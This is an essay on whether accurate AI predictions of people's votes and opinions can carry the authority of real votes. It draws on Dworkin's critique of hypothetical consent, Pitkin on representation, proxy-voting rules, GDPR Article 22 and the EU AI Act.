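### A predictor that is never wrong

If a town of 100 voters about to vote on the bus lane had a predictor that was always right about each of them, the town would still have to choose what to predict.

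| Question | Keep | Remove | No vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will each resident do on polling day? | 24 | 16 | 60 | The lane stays |
| What would each resident mark if she voted? | 48 | 52 | 0 | The lane goes |

Both rows are correct, but they lead to opposite decisions, so the town can't choose between them by accuracy. It needs a rule for which one should count, and somebody with the authority to make that rule.

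The first row is easier to defend because it reproduces the election exactly, including the low turnout. Suppose the driver who complained about the lane is going to vote for its removal, and the predictor lists her as voting that way. That entry is still not her vote, just as a perfect forecast of a jury's verdict does not convict anyone. If she marked "keep" instead, the officials would count her ballot and conclude that the predictor had failed. By assumption this never happens, but her ballot still determines how she voted and whether the prediction was right.

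As a defender can point out, the town could change its present rules and pass a law that counts the predictor's entries as votes. But then the law would make the entries binding, and it could do the same for a predictor that is right 60% of the time. High accuracy would be a reason to pass the law, but would not by itself turn predictions into votes.

The town also could not be sure for long that its predictor was perfect. Even if a thousand predictions all matched real ballots, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 wrong votes in an electorate of a million. More comparisons would reduce this uncertainty, but they require people to keep voting. If the town stopped holding real votes, it would lose its only way to check whether the predictor still worked.

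### Hypothetical agreement

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized a similar inference that people are bound by what they would agree to. Rawls had argued for two principles of justice on the grounds that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

In one of his examples, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, the second player would probably have agreed to a rule that such hands be thrown in. But he didn't, and saying that he would have agreed merely draws attention to how fair the rule is. If he could show that the rule was unfair, his hypothetical agreement would add nothing. An actual agreement would,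 because it can bind people even when they have misjudged their own interests.

Ballots and predictions differ in the same way. If the driver ticks the wrong box, her vote still counts as she marked it, but if a predictor gets her vote wrong, nothing she has done gives anyone a reason to stand by the result.

In Dworkin's other example, which is about timing, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, because that would apply an answer from one set of circumstances to a person who is now in another. A twin built from last year's interview can lead to the same mistake, and so can a model that predicts what the driver would think after a weekend of discussion she never had.

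But Dworkin also allows an exception that defenders of proxies could use. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give weight to the fact that he would consent to a transfusion. That was the man's will at the time and in those circumstances, so he has "lost nothing by not being consulted". Substituted judgment relies on a similar idea. A perfect prediction of today's ballot also matches the driver's will at the time and in the circumstances, so it is fair to ask what the driver has lost.

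If she wanted to make the decision herself, and not only get the result she preferred, she has lost something. The town can ask her, whereas the doctor couldn't ask the bleeding man, and without a vote she has no occasion to reconsider or to refuse to take part. People disagree about how much this matters, and someone who sees voting only as a way to get the right bus lane will think it sentimental to care about the loss.

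### Authorization and accountability

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representative." On one view, representatives are people authorized beforehand to act for others. On another, they are people who must answer for their actions afterwards, for instance by standing for re-election. Pitkin found both views incomplete because neither covers how a representative should behave in between. Still, a proxy has little claim to represent anyone if nobody has authorized it and nobody can hold it to account.

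A predictor fits better with the idea of a representative as someone who resembles the people they represent. Pitkin objected that we hold people to account for what they do, not for what they are like. An accurate sample of the public can inform a decision without having any authority to make it.

Pitkin herself thought representatives should act in people's interests, be responsive to them, and explain any decision that goes against their wishes. A language model can produce a fluent explanation, but it has no office to lose, so any accountability has to fall on the people who supply it or choose to use it.

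### People already bind themselves

This argument may seem to rule out too much, because people often let others decide for them. A woman who signs a power of attorney may be bound by a sale she would have refused. A voter who picks a party list supports dozens of candidates she has never heard of, and they will often vote differently from how she would have. Under a standing instruction, a bank pays a customer's rent every month without anyone making a new decision. Compared with these arrangements, a proxy that a person has trained and can dismiss might represent her rather well.

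Leaving out absent people can also change a decision. The 60 residents who stayed at home would have reversed the town's decision to keep the lane. Anyone who refuses on principle to count predictions must accept that decision, even though most residents would remove the lane.

Both points are right, but the examples work because of what people have signed, regardless of how well anyone predicts them. Suppose a woman would accept €200,000 for her house, and her neighbour, who knows this for certain, signs a contract at that price in her name. There is no sale unless she approves it afterwards. If her attorney, who has her written authority to sell, wrongly thinks she would accept €190,000 and signs at that price, the sale will normally stand, and she can only complain about the attorney.

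A mandate can therefore give someone the authority to decide for another person, which accuracy can't, though the law limits what a mandate may cover. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets a person give an attorney the power to refuse life-sustaining treatment on her behalf, but it doesn't let anyone vote for her in a public election or a referendum.

An attorney or a member of parliament can also notice that something unforeseen has come up and go back to ask. People use standing orders for routine matters such as paying the rent because a standing order can't do this. Where a voting proxy falls between the two depends on how well it detects questions that its owner never had in mind.

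Filling in votes for the 60 absent residents would hide their absence, as with the tenants whose agents spoke for them. Turnout would be 100% on paper, so the council would have little reason to extend voting hours or send out postal ballots.

### What a mandate leaves open

Even if everyone has freely authorized their proxy, the proxies may still be wrong more often about unusual people. A supplier whose proxy is right 95% of the time for 900 typical users and 60% of the time for 100 unusual ones can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 91.5%. A woman in the smaller group who signs because of that figure has agreed to an error rate of 8.5% but gets one of 40%. She probably doesn't know which group she belongs to. Her mandate answers the objection only if she has seen how the proxy does on questions she has answered herself.

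Individual consent helps even less when one model is used to cast many people's votes. Suppose 10,000 people have proxies that each have a 5% chance of misreading a ballot question. If the errors are independent, about 500 votes will be wrong, give or take 40. If all the proxies run on one model that misreads the question for everybody or nobody, there is a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance of 10,000. Each person's own risk is 5% either way, so that risk gives nobody a reason to prefer one arrangement. But in the second case a single mistake can decide the vote. Errors that mostly favor one side can also distort the result, though to a lesser degree.

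The result also binds people who voted for themselves and never authorized a proxy. They bear the effects of other voters' mistakes in an ordinary election too, but under rules that apply to everybody. Proxies would need the same legal backing, in addition to each owner's signature.

A popular language model could act as a proxy for a million people. Rules for human proxies already limit this kind of concentration. In Great Britain, nobody may vote as a proxy for more than four people. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends in its code of good electoral practice that countries limit the number of proxies one voter can hold.

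A mandate also does nothing to stop outsiders from manipulating the model.

It is harder to weigh the practice in judging that people lose when a proxy decides for them. Adults may ignore politics if they like, and a woman who leaves most of a long ballot to her proxy may spend the time she saves on the questions she cares about. But when she has to decide after five years whether to renew the proxy's mandate, she may no longer follow local affairs closely enough to tell whether it has voted as she would want. It would help if mandates expired and if people had to answer a random tenth of the questions before seeing their proxy's answers. Comparing the two sets of answers would also be a way to check the proxy's accuracy.

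### Four arrangements

The objections don't apply equally to every way of using a prediction. The table covers four arrangements and whether each one meets them.

| Arrangement | Nobody authorized it | Errors about unusual people | One model for many | Lost practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Met, if people really decide | Partly met | Partly met | Largely met |
| Default with a veto | Met only for those who check | Met only for those who check | Not met | Partly met |
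| Abstention when unsure | Not met | Not met, unless it asks them | Not met | Partly met, if it asks them |
| Binding, with prior authorization | Met for those who signed | Not met | Not met without a limit | Not met |

When the output is only advice, people can correct some of the model's errors. A councillor who knows the early-shift workers can point out that the figure for their group looks wrong. This also fits the Polis researchers' rule that predictions should amplify people's voices and never replace them. But a council that has followed the model in all fifty of its decisions, without ever discussing the figure, is hardly treating it as advice. A council that sometimes departs from the prediction and records its reasons gives better evidence that the councillors are making the decisions themselves.

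A veto lets each person make the final decision, provided she uses it. Only eight of Habermolt's 91 users ever revised an opinion, so for most people the default is likely to become the decision. Even an otherwise perfect predictor will be wrong about a resident who dislikes being predictable and does the opposite of whatever prediction she reads in the notice.

Abstaining when a prediction is uncertain can exclude the people who most need a vote of their own. Suppose 1,000 people have authorized proxies. Of the 800 with common patterns of views, 52% support a proposal, and of the 200 with unusual patterns, 25% do. Overall support is 46.6%, so the proposal should fail. If the model abstains for the 200 because its predictions for them are uncertain, support among the remaining votes is 52% and the proposal passes. If the 200 are asked to vote instead and a representative half of them reply,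 support is 49% and the proposal fails. Asking people only when predictions are uncertain would still miss errors made with high confidence, like those in the Polis example.

Binding use needs the most safeguards, and powers of attorney suggest some. The mandate should name the subjects it covers, have an end date and be easy to revoke, and somebody should be liable for misuse. With those in place, it seems defensible for an investor to let a model's predictions determine how her fund votes her shares, since the fund votes them anyway and she can sell. A patient could also write in her directive that a predictor should decide for her when her relatives disagree. She would be choosing a decision-maker, as she might choose her sister, so the prediction would have her authority even if it were wrong. In public elections, a voter's consent alone would not be enough, because the result binds everyone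 else.

### Synthetic opinion in government

Governments could use predicted opinion as advice without any of these mechanisms. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) claims that public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to policies, such as how rural voters would respond to a climate law. But the article names no agency or decision, so it is weak evidence that the practice is common.

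The article describes a useful test from the Collective Intelligence Project. A model receives a group's demographic details and earlier answers, predicts how the group's answers to a new question will be distributed, and is scored on how close it comes to the real distribution. An agency could use the test to learn which groups a model misjudges, but the test isn't meant to settle whether the agency should use the model at all. The article also states that synthetic publics must not replace consultations required by law.

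Simulations of behaviour are better documented. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with policymakers in emergency preparedness, who used simulations to refine their procedures. One of them explained that the policy, protecting life and property, stayed the same. The simulation helped them carry out a goal they had already chosen, which is a much safer use than predicting what the public wants.

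*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes conditions even for simulations that only inform decisions. It says policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, simulate populations without their participation, or simulate without accountability. A simulation of how immigrants respond to policy, for example, could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport people. In the second case, a more accurate simulation would do more harm.

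Luo and colleagues argue that participation should include helping to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and a formal opportunity to contest how officials interpret it, as well as seeing the results. For accountability, they want an official record of who made each important choice, and they want the body that commissions a simulation not to control its validation. They also call on developers to publish reports on how they built a simulation and how others have used it.

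These conditions would make a simulation's advice more trustworthy, but they don't authorize it to speak for a community. A community can help design a simulation without any of its members giving it that authority. The conditions also reduce the savings that make simulations attractive, since an agency that consults a community at every stage could ask for its opinion at the same time. Luo and colleagues argue that once a provisional result enters the policy record, it can become the baseline against which people calibrate later models, which is a reason to keep real and simulated answers apart.

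### The law on automated decisions and voting

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way if it is based solely on automated processing. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under these two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about political opinions and health.

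Having an official approve every output may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a probability can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a patient predictor's output might also count as a decision if doctors almost always followed it. It is less clear whether the article covers a decision to keep a bus lane because a model predicted majority support, since that decision isn't about any particular person. Recording a vote in the driver's name comes closer to being covered, because it uses up a right that belongs to her.

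Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. The existing article still applies, and negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

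The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. They remain legal, but providers must meet requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The high-risk uses include systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote in one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly, to include local elections and intended effects on turnout. An AI application that compares a voter's views with party positions and recommends the closest match is high-risk. A twin that advises its owner how to vote would probably be high-risk too, and adding a human reviewer would not change that.

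The draft guidelines exclude neutral opinion research, academic models of voting and machines that only count ballots. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the democracy organization EPD, argues that voter analytics should count as high-risk when the output feeds into efforts to influence voters. EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they will not be binding. The main duties for standalone high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027.

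The entry is a worse fit for a twin that votes without telling its owner. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organizing a campaign. Read literally, this exemption might cover the silent twin, even though such a twin would affect the result far more directly than an application that only gives advice. The drafters presumably assumed that people would cast their own votes.

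Electoral law is the more obvious barrier. Germany's Federal Electoral Act allows people to vote only once and only in person, and rules out voting through a representative. Germans can also vote by post, so "in person" means that the voter makes the choice herself. Britain allows proxies, but a proxy has to be a person who is eligible to vote. Neither country could count a twin's vote without changing these rules, even if the twin's owner had authorized it and it had always predicted her choices correctly.
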